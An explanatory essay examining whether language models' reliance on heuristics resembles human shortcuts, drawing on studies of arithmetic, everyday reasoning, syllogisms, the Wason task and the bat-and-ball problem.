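# Where the Comparison Between Human and Language-Model Heuristics Breaks Down

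## Why are people's mental shortcuts compared with those of language models?

A heuristic is a shortcut that gives the right answer in many cases, used in place of a procedure that would work in all of them. Psychologists have studied the heuristics of human judgment since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have applied the word to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Critics argue that a model that depends on shortcuts does not reason. Defenders answer that people depend on shortcuts too, and that nobody takes this as proof that people cannot reason.

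The dispute intensified in June 2025, after researchers at Apple reported how language models had done on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255. Some large models could solve the puzzle with six discs but were failing by eight. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, included the verdict that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent", but acknowledged that many people also go wrong with eight discs. Zvi's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* quoted one defender of the models, who replied that humans do not solve a ten-disc tower by hand either.

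The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called this kind of reply true but incomplete. He argued that people build machines to do what people cannot, and that a calculator makes no arithmetic errors. He accepts that models fail where people do, but still considers such models poor machines by the standard we apply to calculators.

Other defenders make a broader case. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people and 46 language models about everyday events and found that small changes in wording led both to make mistakes. They argue that if such mistakes show that models do not reason, then by the same standard people don't "really reason" either. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, whose argument Johnson summarised for the University of California, argue similarly about false statements, since people also have false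 memories and biases. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* questions the contrast itself, arguing that people have no tidy inner model of the world, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well.

Set out in steps, the defence runs:

1. Language models answer many questions by heuristics.
2. People answer many questions by heuristics.
3. People who use heuristics still count as reasoners.
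4. The heuristics of people and of models are alike in the respects that matter for counting as a reasoner. **(The premise in question.)**
5. So a model's use of heuristics does not show that it fails to reason.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2025) gives a reason to doubt the fourth. She grants that people probably mix heuristics with abstract models of the world, but thinks they likely cannot learn nearly as many specific rules as a language model can. She guesses that limits of memory, speed and energy would therefore force people towards more abstract models, which work in new situations where a large set of specific rules fails.

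If premise 4 is false, this defence fails, though other arguments may still support its conclusion. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that models which write out their steps do reason, though differently from humans. They hold that the useful question is whether this reasoning is "human-level", regardless of how closely it resembles human thought.

### Two traditions on human heuristics

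The best-known account is *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. It compares judgments of probability with judgments of distance. The more sharply people see an object, the closer they think it is. This rule is partly valid, because distant things do look hazier, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in clear air. Judgments of probability show similarly systematic errors. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. Half were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds on "engineer" should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, but both groups gave essentially the same answers. People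 judged by how well the sketch fitted the stereotype, and they ignored the proportions even when the sketch contained no useful information. When they had no sketch at all, they used the proportions correctly.

Errors of this sort have a direction. Anyone who knows the shortcut can say beforehand which questions will defeat it.

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality, which treats heuristics as tools for a mind that cannot work everything out. Gerd Gigerenzer later built on it with a research programme on "fast and frugal" thinking. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient processes that ignore part of the information. They argue that ignoring information need not reduce accuracy, and that experiments must determine how well a shortcut works in an uncertain world. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic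 Reasoning in AI*, add that calling a shortcut a bias assumes the full analysis was possible. Where it was not, the shortcut may have been the best option available.

This second tradition makes the comparison with models harder, because human shortcuts fit human limits and models have different limits. Mukherjee and Chang distinguish two ways a model might acquire a heuristic. It may use the heuristic instrumentally, to save computation when a full analysis would require too much, or it may have absorbed the heuristic from human writing. In the second case, the model would repeat a human error without having the human limits that excuse it.

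### A shortcut and a procedure for the same sum

To add 46 and 37 by column addition, you start on the right. 6 + 7 is 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 83. Column addition is a general procedure, a fixed series of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind.

One shortcut is to round both numbers to the nearest ten and add them, which gives 50 + 40 = 90. The next step is to work out the last digit exactly, which is 3, and pick the number nearest to 90 that ends in 3. This gives 93, which is wrong, but on 48 + 39 the same shortcut gives 87, which is right. Of the hundred possible pairs of final digits, the shortcut gives the right answer for 69 and the wrong answer for 21, and for the other 10 it leaves two candidates equally near. On a test made up of sums like 48 + 39, every answer from the shortcut would be correct.

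Column addition also relies on memorised facts, but the sums of single digits and the rule for carrying are enough to add numbers of any length. So a method is not a heuristic just because it uses remembered patterns. The forum post *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* builds on this, proposing that simple functions feeding into one another may be all that a neural network contains and all that it needs. The post acknowledges that its main weakness is that a large enough bag can describe any computation. The two methods for 46 + 37 differ in which sums they can solve, and harder sums will show this difference.

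Language models do seem to add and subtract by something closer to the shortcut when they answer at once. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, calculated 226 − 68. One unit in the network became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other units responded to other patterns, and their small contributions combined to produce the answer, 158. The researchers found neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They found similar results in three other models, all of them old by now.

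### How a language model gets its methods

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and repeats this a huge number of times. Any ability to add comes from this process rather than from a rule someone wrote, so researchers check whether two factors that should be irrelevant to a sum affect the model's answer. One is output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. The other is task frequency, which is how often that kind of task appears in the training text.

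In further training, as Kempt and Lavie describe it, the model often learns first from worked solutions that people have written. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to good ones. A second model that imitates human preferences may judge the answers or, in mathematics and programming, software may check whether they are correct.

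A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For a four-digit sum, it can include lines such as "Write down 0, carry over 1", an example from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write such steps. The steps help because the model's own text becomes part of its input, so a carried digit stays available for the next column. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a test of sentences with clauses nested inside one another, a Claude model's score on one set of hard questions rose from 18.0% to 58.8% when it could reason first. A model can therefore write out a general procedure even if it uses a heuristic for each step.

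A problem is out of distribution when it differs in kind from the examples in a system's training or tests. Mitchell discusses OthelloGPT, a small network that learned from 20 million simulated games to predict legal moves in the board game Othello almost perfectly. A later analysis suggested that it tracked the board through many local rules, some of them about three or four particular squares. Such rules do not adapt easily to a ten-by-ten board, though the rules of Othello stay the same. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus says he has criticized this weakness of neural networks since 1998.

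### Four ways in which two systems can be alike

In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, the critics objected to the models' process, while the reply that people also fail at tall towers concerned accuracy. Premise 4 covers at least four separate claims. People and models might have similar overall accuracy, the share of questions they get right. They might have the same error pattern, missing the same items and giving the same wrong answers. They might reach their answers by the same process. They might also have the same control over that process, which includes dropping a shortcut when it is inadequate and noticing, without a prompt, that an answer may be wrong (error monitoring).

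People and models can be equally accurate but make different errors, just as two pupils can each score 50 out of 100 with no correct answer in common. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, people averaged 71%, and Google's gemma-4-31b did about as well. The smaller gemma-4-12b scored only 61%, but its errors matched people's more closely than any other model's did. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% and resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

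We also can't conclude from similar errors that people and models use the same process. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and give only the answer. In most of its mistakes, Claude Opus 4.1 carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. A pupil doing column addition could make the same mistakes, but the pupil works from right to left, while a model that writes only the answer produces the leftmost digit first.

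A language model can give the same correct answer and explanation as a person but reach the answer differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1. A schoolchild would give the same answer and explanation, but would probably have used a different method from the model's.

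Studdiford and Lupyan try to infer the process behind errors by switching off parts of gemma-4-12b. Removing the parts most sensitive to a question's incidental content made the model's answers much less like people's, which suggests that pattern matching produces the resemblance. This is better evidence than a score for how closely the answers match, but it covers only the model because, as they note, nobody can run the same intervention on a person.

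Two systems may use the same shortcut but differ in whether they can set it aside. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), when Gemini Pro added numbers in its own way, its errors fitted no simple formula, possibly because it used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When it was told to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed algorithm, its errors fell on the predicted curve, but the experimenters had chosen that procedure. Similarly, in Mukherjee and Chang's study, a model judged a combination of two traits more probable than one of the traits alone, and corrected itself only after the researchers reminded it of the logical rule.

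People do not always correct their mistakes unprompted. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that a person who has misjudged one of their scenarios can step back and see the mistake, but their participants tended to repeat an error when asked the same question again. Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is what it could do under fair conditions. Anyone who attributes people's mistakes to performance and a model's to competence has assumed the difference they set out to prove.

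The degree of likeness that premise 4 requires depends on how the verdict will be used. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) links the question to how far people can trust AI and how closely they need to supervise it. For a job made up of familiar cases, equal accuracy may be enough. A supervisor who has to catch the remaining errors also needs to know the error pattern. On out-of-distribution problems, past scores are weak evidence of both accuracy and the error pattern, so the comparison with people has to rest on process and control, for which evidence is hardest to get.

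## Where do people and models make the same mistakes?

The best evidence that people and models take similar shortcuts comes from questions about everyday events. Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 very short stories, each with a blank and two ways to fill it. The missing part was either the outcome of an event or its cause. The stories covered 11 kinds of situation, such as objects moving, objects getting wet or warm, and people turning to face another way. The researchers tested 46 language models and 142 people, not counting participants they excluded for failing attention checks or answering implausibly fast. Each person answered 55 questions.

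In one story, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, because turning around doesn't change where either of them is. The answer is the same if a painting replaces Chicago, but people and models both did worse on that version. On compass questions of this type, people were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby things. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions.

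In another pair of stories, Ali turns on the stove. When the soup is on the stove, people and models correctly answer that it gets warmer. When the soup is on the table, it should get colder, but both still tend to choose "warmer". In a follow-up experiment that changed only what was on the table, 79% of people answered correctly when it was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions are somewhat ambiguous. A reader may assume that a story mentions a stove because the stove matters, which makes "warmer" a reasonable guess. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the story about coffee mentions the stove too.

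People averaged only 71%. To check whether many of them were clicking without reading, the researchers tested a second group and later repeated the questions that each person had got wrong. Participants wrote justifications for their wrong answers, and a first error multiplied the odds of a second by 3.84, which is more consistent than guessing would produce.

The model that best matched people was gemma-4-12b. The researchers measured how strongly it favoured the right word over the wrong one, and averaged this for each kind of situation and each type of blank. The 22 averages had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The match was only moderate for single questions, but in 15 of the 22 groups of questions, the model predicted an individual participant's answers about as well as the average of the other participants did.

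To find which parts of the network produced this resemblance, Studdiford and Lupyan then studied its attention heads, which carry information from one word of the text to another. For each story they wrote three variants that changed an irrelevant detail, such as swapping the painting for a mountain, and three that changed the answer, such as swapping north for south. They copied a head's activity from a variant into the network while it was processing the original story, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content and others mainly to the relation that determined the answer.

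Switching off the content-sensitive heads made gemma-4-12b much less like people. Switching off the heads that tracked the relation reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads did. The same pattern held across the 15 models that best matched people. However, switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads did. This complicates the pattern-matching explanation, because part of the lost resemblance may come from general damage to the model.

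### Better models share fewer errors

Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%) resemble people less, and newer models have overtaken both. If the trend continues, the models that make the same mistakes as people will mostly be ones that few people would choose for difficult work.

Some of this decline follows from the error rates alone. People missed 29% of the questions, so a model that misses 10% cannot share most of those errors, whatever method it uses. The decline therefore does not show that stronger models reason in a less human way. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models still match patterns but have learned patterns better suited to the task, though they could not inspect the models' internal mechanisms to check. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on questions that people more often got wrong, so the same questions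 may be hard even for a model that avoids people's errors.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested this idea on abductive reasoning, another kind of problem, in which one chooses the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of the 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and two accounts of what happened in between. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The first account is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone, and the second, which is correct, is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

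The 120 participants each saw 40 items and were right 78.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 82.5% on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on items that it got wrong. People also scored 84.6% on items that at least three quarters of the study's eight models got right, and 48.7% on items that at least three quarters got wrong. Models tended to write more on items that took people longer, after adjusting for item length. That correlation ranged from 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the only non-reasoning model of the eight, to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

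Arthur argues that the models cannot simply have memorised the answers, because then they would have made almost no errors. That seems right, but the study is better evidence that people and models find the same items difficult than that they make the same mistakes. The averages imply that DeepSeek-R1 missed only about 17 items. People scored 47.8% on those items, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options, so about half of their answers disagreed with the model's. The dataset's creators had also used an older language model to select pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart, and some official answers may be debatable.

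### Believable conclusions and bad arguments

Psychologists had documented similar errors in logic long before language models existed. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. Told that all students read and that some people who read write essays, many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. Far fewer accept that some students are professors when told that all students read and that some people who read are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on logical judgment a content effect. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

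The Wason selection task, from the 1960s, produces another content effect. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule states that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct way to test the rule is to turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break it. Most people choose D and 3, and in one earlier study even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on an abstract version of the task. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

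Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of both tasks to people and to models of that period, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, people and models were more accurate when the logical answer agreed with common belief, and they tended to get the same arguments wrong. On the card task, people and models both did better with realistic rules. The models generally did better on this task than the participants, who as a group did not score significantly above chance.

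However, people and models made different errors on the card task. People tended to turn over the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this mistake less often, but more often chose a card like F, which cannot break the rule. This difference depended partly on how the researchers converted the models' probabilities into answers. With another scoring method, some models' errors looked more like people's.

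Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared content effects. Models may have copied bad inferences from the people who wrote their training text. Or people and models may both have adapted to a world in which believable conclusions are usually true, so that relying on belief helps people judge everyday arguments and models predict everyday text. The second explanation would better support the claim that people and models use heuristics in the same way, because the shortcut would serve the same purpose in each. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing a model's training data and checking whether the content effects also change.

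*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later work that found content effects in models on other rules of logic. But the best models now show almost no content effects on syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. They measured belief bias as accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree, minus accuracy on arguments where the two conflict. Four models had a bias below 2 percentage points, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 99.6% of the arguments correctly. At the other extreme, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of 46.9 points.

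The bias score for Llama 3.2 3B is misleading. The test counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so most of the arguments where logic and "belief" agreed were invalid. Given the number of arguments of each type, a model that rejected every argument would get 64 of the 82 agreeing cases right but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones. That would give it a bias score of 52 points, even though belief played no part in its answers. Llama accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its score probably reflects a tendency to reject arguments regardless of content. The low bias scores are more trustworthy, because a model that gets nearly every argument right can't show much bias of any kind.

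Writing out the steps does not always remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were told to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were plausible, their chains of thought often looked logical but justified whichever answer fitted common knowledge. Kim and colleagues, cited in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found that models do learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world, which may explain why the bias persists.

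The UFAL-CUNI system avoids the problem by using a model only to translate each argument into logical notation. A conventional theorem-proving program then checks whether the argument is valid. People also use outside help for this kind of problem, and Studdiford and Lupyan mention diagrams and pen-and-paper methods. They say they know of no evidence that training in these methods improves everyday reasoning.

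### What makes a comparison fair?

The conditions of a test can create a difference between two systems or hide one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws lessons from research on infants and animals. In a puppet show, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they have some competence in physics. Their performance doesn't show it when they drop their toys, because they have poor control of their hands.

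A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

When comparing people with machines, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or designing a suitable version of the task for each. One study used images that looked like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifier could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. By contrast, when researchers trained nine image networks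 to judge whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, all nine stayed at or near chance. Firestone could find no difference in the conditions that would explain this failure. This example concerns image networks of that time and is weak evidence about today's language models.

Some tests have also been unfair to language models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the questions. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more deeply nested clauses than the people had been tested on.

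Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use this case to illustrate a wider problem, anthropocentric bias, by which they mean judging models by human standards without a good reason. One form, which they call auxiliary oversight, is concluding that a model lacks an ability when something else caused its failure. For example, the test may have demanded an extra skill or left the model no room to write out its steps. The model may also contain both a general procedure and a cruder shortcut for the same task, and the shortcut may interfere with the general procedure.

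Without limits, this argument could excuse any failure. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, and the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles required counting, which models could not do reliably without running code. Millière and Rathkopf propose settling such disputes by checking whether the failure came from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires looking inside the network. Until someone does, the claim that a distraction such as counting caused the failure is only a hypothesis, and even if it is correct, the user still gets a wrong answer.

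The other form of the bias is mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a successful method because people do not use it. A model with a general procedure for addition that differed from column addition would still be competent at addition. In an earlier version of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard because it is the only undisputed example of reasoning in language and because models learn from human text. They accept that research has to start from human abilities but deny that a model must match those abilities in every respect to count as competent. Like Kempt and Lavie, they allow that a model could reason without sharing human heuristics.

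Comparisons should also test people fairly. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, while participants read two or three sentences and pressed a key. More thought might have helped them. In the card task run by Lampinen and colleagues, the slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, were above chance on realistic rules, and the rest were not. So the gap between 90% and 71% may exaggerate the model's advantage over people who are trying hard. Some claimed differences have no human comparison at all, such as the sensitivity to output probability that researchers report in models but have yet to test for in people.

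### The charge of a double standard

Some defenders of language models think the problem goes beyond badly matched tests. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro describes a pattern of argument in which a critic starts out convinced that some kind of being cannot have an ability. When the being behaves as if it had the ability, the critic reclassifies the behaviour as imitation. If the critic would do this whatever the evidence, the conviction can't be tested. Gilestro finds the same pattern in the history of research on animal minds.

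One of Gilestro's tests for this trap is to ask whether the critic would apply the same standard to people. Early language models often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, partly because models receive text in pieces of several letters. Critics treated the error as proof that the models understood nothing. People cannot instantly multiply 347 by 892, but nobody concludes from this that they cannot think.

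Critics can also overrate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Studdiford and Lupyan's results show how easily this can happen, since few critics would have guessed that almost everyone would get the stew question wrong.

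In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a May 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica criticizes a related argument, that we should not expect models to describe their own reasoning accurately because humans can't either. Jessica calls this bad logic because very different processes can both produce inaccurate reports, and we have no solid reason to think that the processes in humans and models are similar. Jessica adds that words like "reasoning" get their meaning partly from inner experience. People can sometimes tell whether they are really thinking or just going through the motions. In a reply to a reader, Jessica says that the point is philosophical and that people need not stop using these words for machines.

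Gilestro is right that an error cannot prove a model does not reason if people who reason also make it. The studies of everyday events and syllogisms provide many such errors. But Jessica is right that shared errors do not show that people and models are alike. A child and Claude 3.5 Haiku might both inaccurately describe how they did a sum, even though they added in quite different ways.

Each argument also has a weakness. Jessica's appeal to inner experience cannot settle a dispute about errors, because no result from these experiments would support or weaken it. Gilestro's comparison with multiplication covers only one kind of limit. People usually know that they can't work out 347 × 892 in their heads, but the models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" gave an answer anyway. A critic who objects to that difference is not obviously applying a double standard.

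Gilestro accepts that a critic may have a principled reason to treat people and machines differently in a particular case, and that some doubts about models are serious, including the worry that tests reward plausible answers more than intelligence. But Gilestro asks critics to say which property they think models lack and what result would change their minds.

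## Can people and models set a shortcut aside and follow a rule?

A critic responding to Gilestro's request could name control as the missing property, arguing that people can drop a shortcut and follow a rule when a problem calls for one, while models can't. Experiments can test this claim. It would be false if models reliably gave up a tempting answer and carried out the right procedure, and it would look weaker if people did so less often than the critic supposes.

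Psychologists usually discuss this kind of control in terms of dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into two types. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, describe Type 1 processes as autonomous, meaning that once triggered, they run without working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processes depend on working memory. They let a person reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from their actual beliefs, which Evans and Stanovich call cognitive decoupling. In their account, as in Daniel Kahneman's, a Type 1 process produces a quick default answer, which Type 2 thinking may or may not change.

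Many readers know the two types as System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich have dropped those names because they suggest that each type of thinking has a single location in the brain. They also reject the assumptions that fast thinking is always Type 1 and that Type 1 thinking causes all mistakes. Speed, consciousness and rule-following often accompany one type or the other, but only working memory and decoupling define the difference. Some critics want to abandon the division altogether. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, for instance, argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules.

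### The bat-and-ball problem

Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, so what is the price of the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

This gives 2x = 0.10, so x = 0.05 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, included this problem in a three-question test. In the second question, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, but 100 is tempting. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people have to work out when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, but many people say day 24. The 3,428 people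 who took the test, most of them American undergraduates, averaged 1.24 correct answers out of 3. A third got none right, and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest average (2.18), fewer than half got all three right.

Most people who get the problem wrong answer 10 cents. In a later online sample, reported in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 53.2% said 10 cents, 43.5% gave the correct answer of 5 cents, and 3.3% said something else. Frederick found signs that people who got the answer right had thought of the wrong one first. Some had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out in favour of 5, but nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 5 cents guessed that 62% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 10 cents guessed 92%, presumably because they had not realised their answer was wrong.

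Most of these people could do the algebra, but many of them saw no reason to start calculating on the bat-and-ball problem. Frederick's respondents did much better on a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The method is the same (subtract 13 from 37 and halve the result, so the bagel costs 12 cents), but no answer springs to mind, so people have to work it out.

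### How well do people follow rules?

Frederick gives the square root of 19,163 as an example of a problem that leaves no room for intuition. Anyone who knows the procedure and has the patience can reach 138.43 by following the steps. People have relied on this kind of rule-following for centuries in bookkeeping and navigation.

Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992), in *The Case for Rules in Reasoning*, asked whether people use abstract rules to think about everyday matters or only compare new cases with ones they remember. They proposed eight tests for rule use. For example, people who follow an abstract rule should do as well with unfamiliar material as with familiar material, and training in the abstract rule should help them with concrete problems. They found good evidence that people use several rules, including modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P") and the law of large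 numbers, which makes a large sample a better guide than a small one. People who learned the law of large numbers in the abstract reasoned better about everyday cases that the training had not covered.

People can also start following a rule as soon as they hear it. If you ask a friend to tap the table whenever you name a vegetable, they can do it without practice, even though they have never heard that instruction before.

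People don't always apply a rule they know. Almost any adult can explain that a number is even if its last digit is even. In experiments by Lupyan (2013), which Studdiford and Lupyan describe, people who could state this rule often judged 798 to be odd, apparently because its two odd digits make it look odd. Many who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400.

Practice alone doesn't stop people from making the bat-and-ball error. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 online participants who took Frederick's test up to 25 times. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 correct answers per extra attempt, and all the gain came from the minority who kept spending time on the questions.

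Some people answer correctly without having to set a shortcut aside. In *Fast logic*, Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then gave them time to reconsider. To prevent deliberation at the first stage, they set a tight deadline and gave people something else to hold in memory. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used this two-response method in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. Few final answers were correct, and *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* explains that many of the people who ended up correct had already been right at the first stage.

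Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves*, suggest that a procedure people first carry out with effort could later become quick. They gave people 50 standard and control versions of the problem. Most people who started with the tempting answer kept giving it to the end, but the few who worked out the solution could usually give it as their first hunch from then on.

Researchers disagree about how many correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive. *Slower is not always better* reports that people took longer to give the correct answer than the tempting one, which fits the older view that reflection corrects intuition. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Meyer and Frederick report 59 studies with more than 73,000 participants. They doubt that most correct answers are intuitive, but they also found that many people kept their first answer even after seeing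 simple arithmetic that contradicted it. On either view, a critic who says people can set the shortcut aside has to admit that most of them don't do so on this problem.

### What can a model do in one pass?

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and the input passes through all of them once for each piece of text it writes. When the model has to answer immediately, it can't write out intermediate steps first. The partial shortcuts that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B operate under these conditions. The researchers also examined another model at several stages of training and found that the same kind of shortcut already accounted for most of its accuracy early on.

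Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a procedure in three models of about the same size. The models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like the hands of several clocks, and add by combining the rotations. The study covered only numbers up to 99, so it doesn't show that the method would work for sums of any length.

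Anthropic's study of 36 + 59 also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did more than look up remembered answers. One of the model's two paths included a component for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. In the longer technical report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used the same component to predict the year a numbered journal volume came out. The text didn't look like a sum, but the year depended on one. So a partial shortcut can be quite general, even if it is not the method children learn at school.

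The model's explanation that it had carried the 1 was still wrong. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them. Its ability to state the rule is therefore weak evidence that it used the rule. Similarly, some people describe even numbers correctly and then call 798 odd, but they get the answer wrong, while the model got it right by another method.

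*Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Large Language Models but Disappeared in ChatGPT* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) also tested models on problems like the bat and ball, using new versions so that the models could not simply recall the published answers. The larger models of the GPT-3 generation tended to give the tempting answer. ChatGPT mostly gave the correct one, often after writing out the steps. It still did better than the older models when it had to answer at once, much like the people in the two-response studies whose first answers were already right.

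A correct first answer may depend on recognising a famous problem rather than applying the rule. Mukherjee and Chang tested this with the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The model they tested never made this mistake when they changed only Linda's name. It made the mistake in 73% of trials when they described a person's writing and asked a similar question about the person's job and interests, and in 96% of trials in another version that asked who had written a paragraph.

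### Writing out the steps

Some procedures take many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A network that answers immediately can use only its fixed number of layers, however long the problem is, but each piece of text it writes before answering gives it another pass through all of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a mathematical analysis of how this helps transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial function of the input's length (its square or cube, for example), an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them.

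A model that writes out its steps can still make mistakes within each one. Writing out the steps greatly improves models' performance on shift ciphers, for example, but they still make more mistakes when the decoded message is unlikely text.

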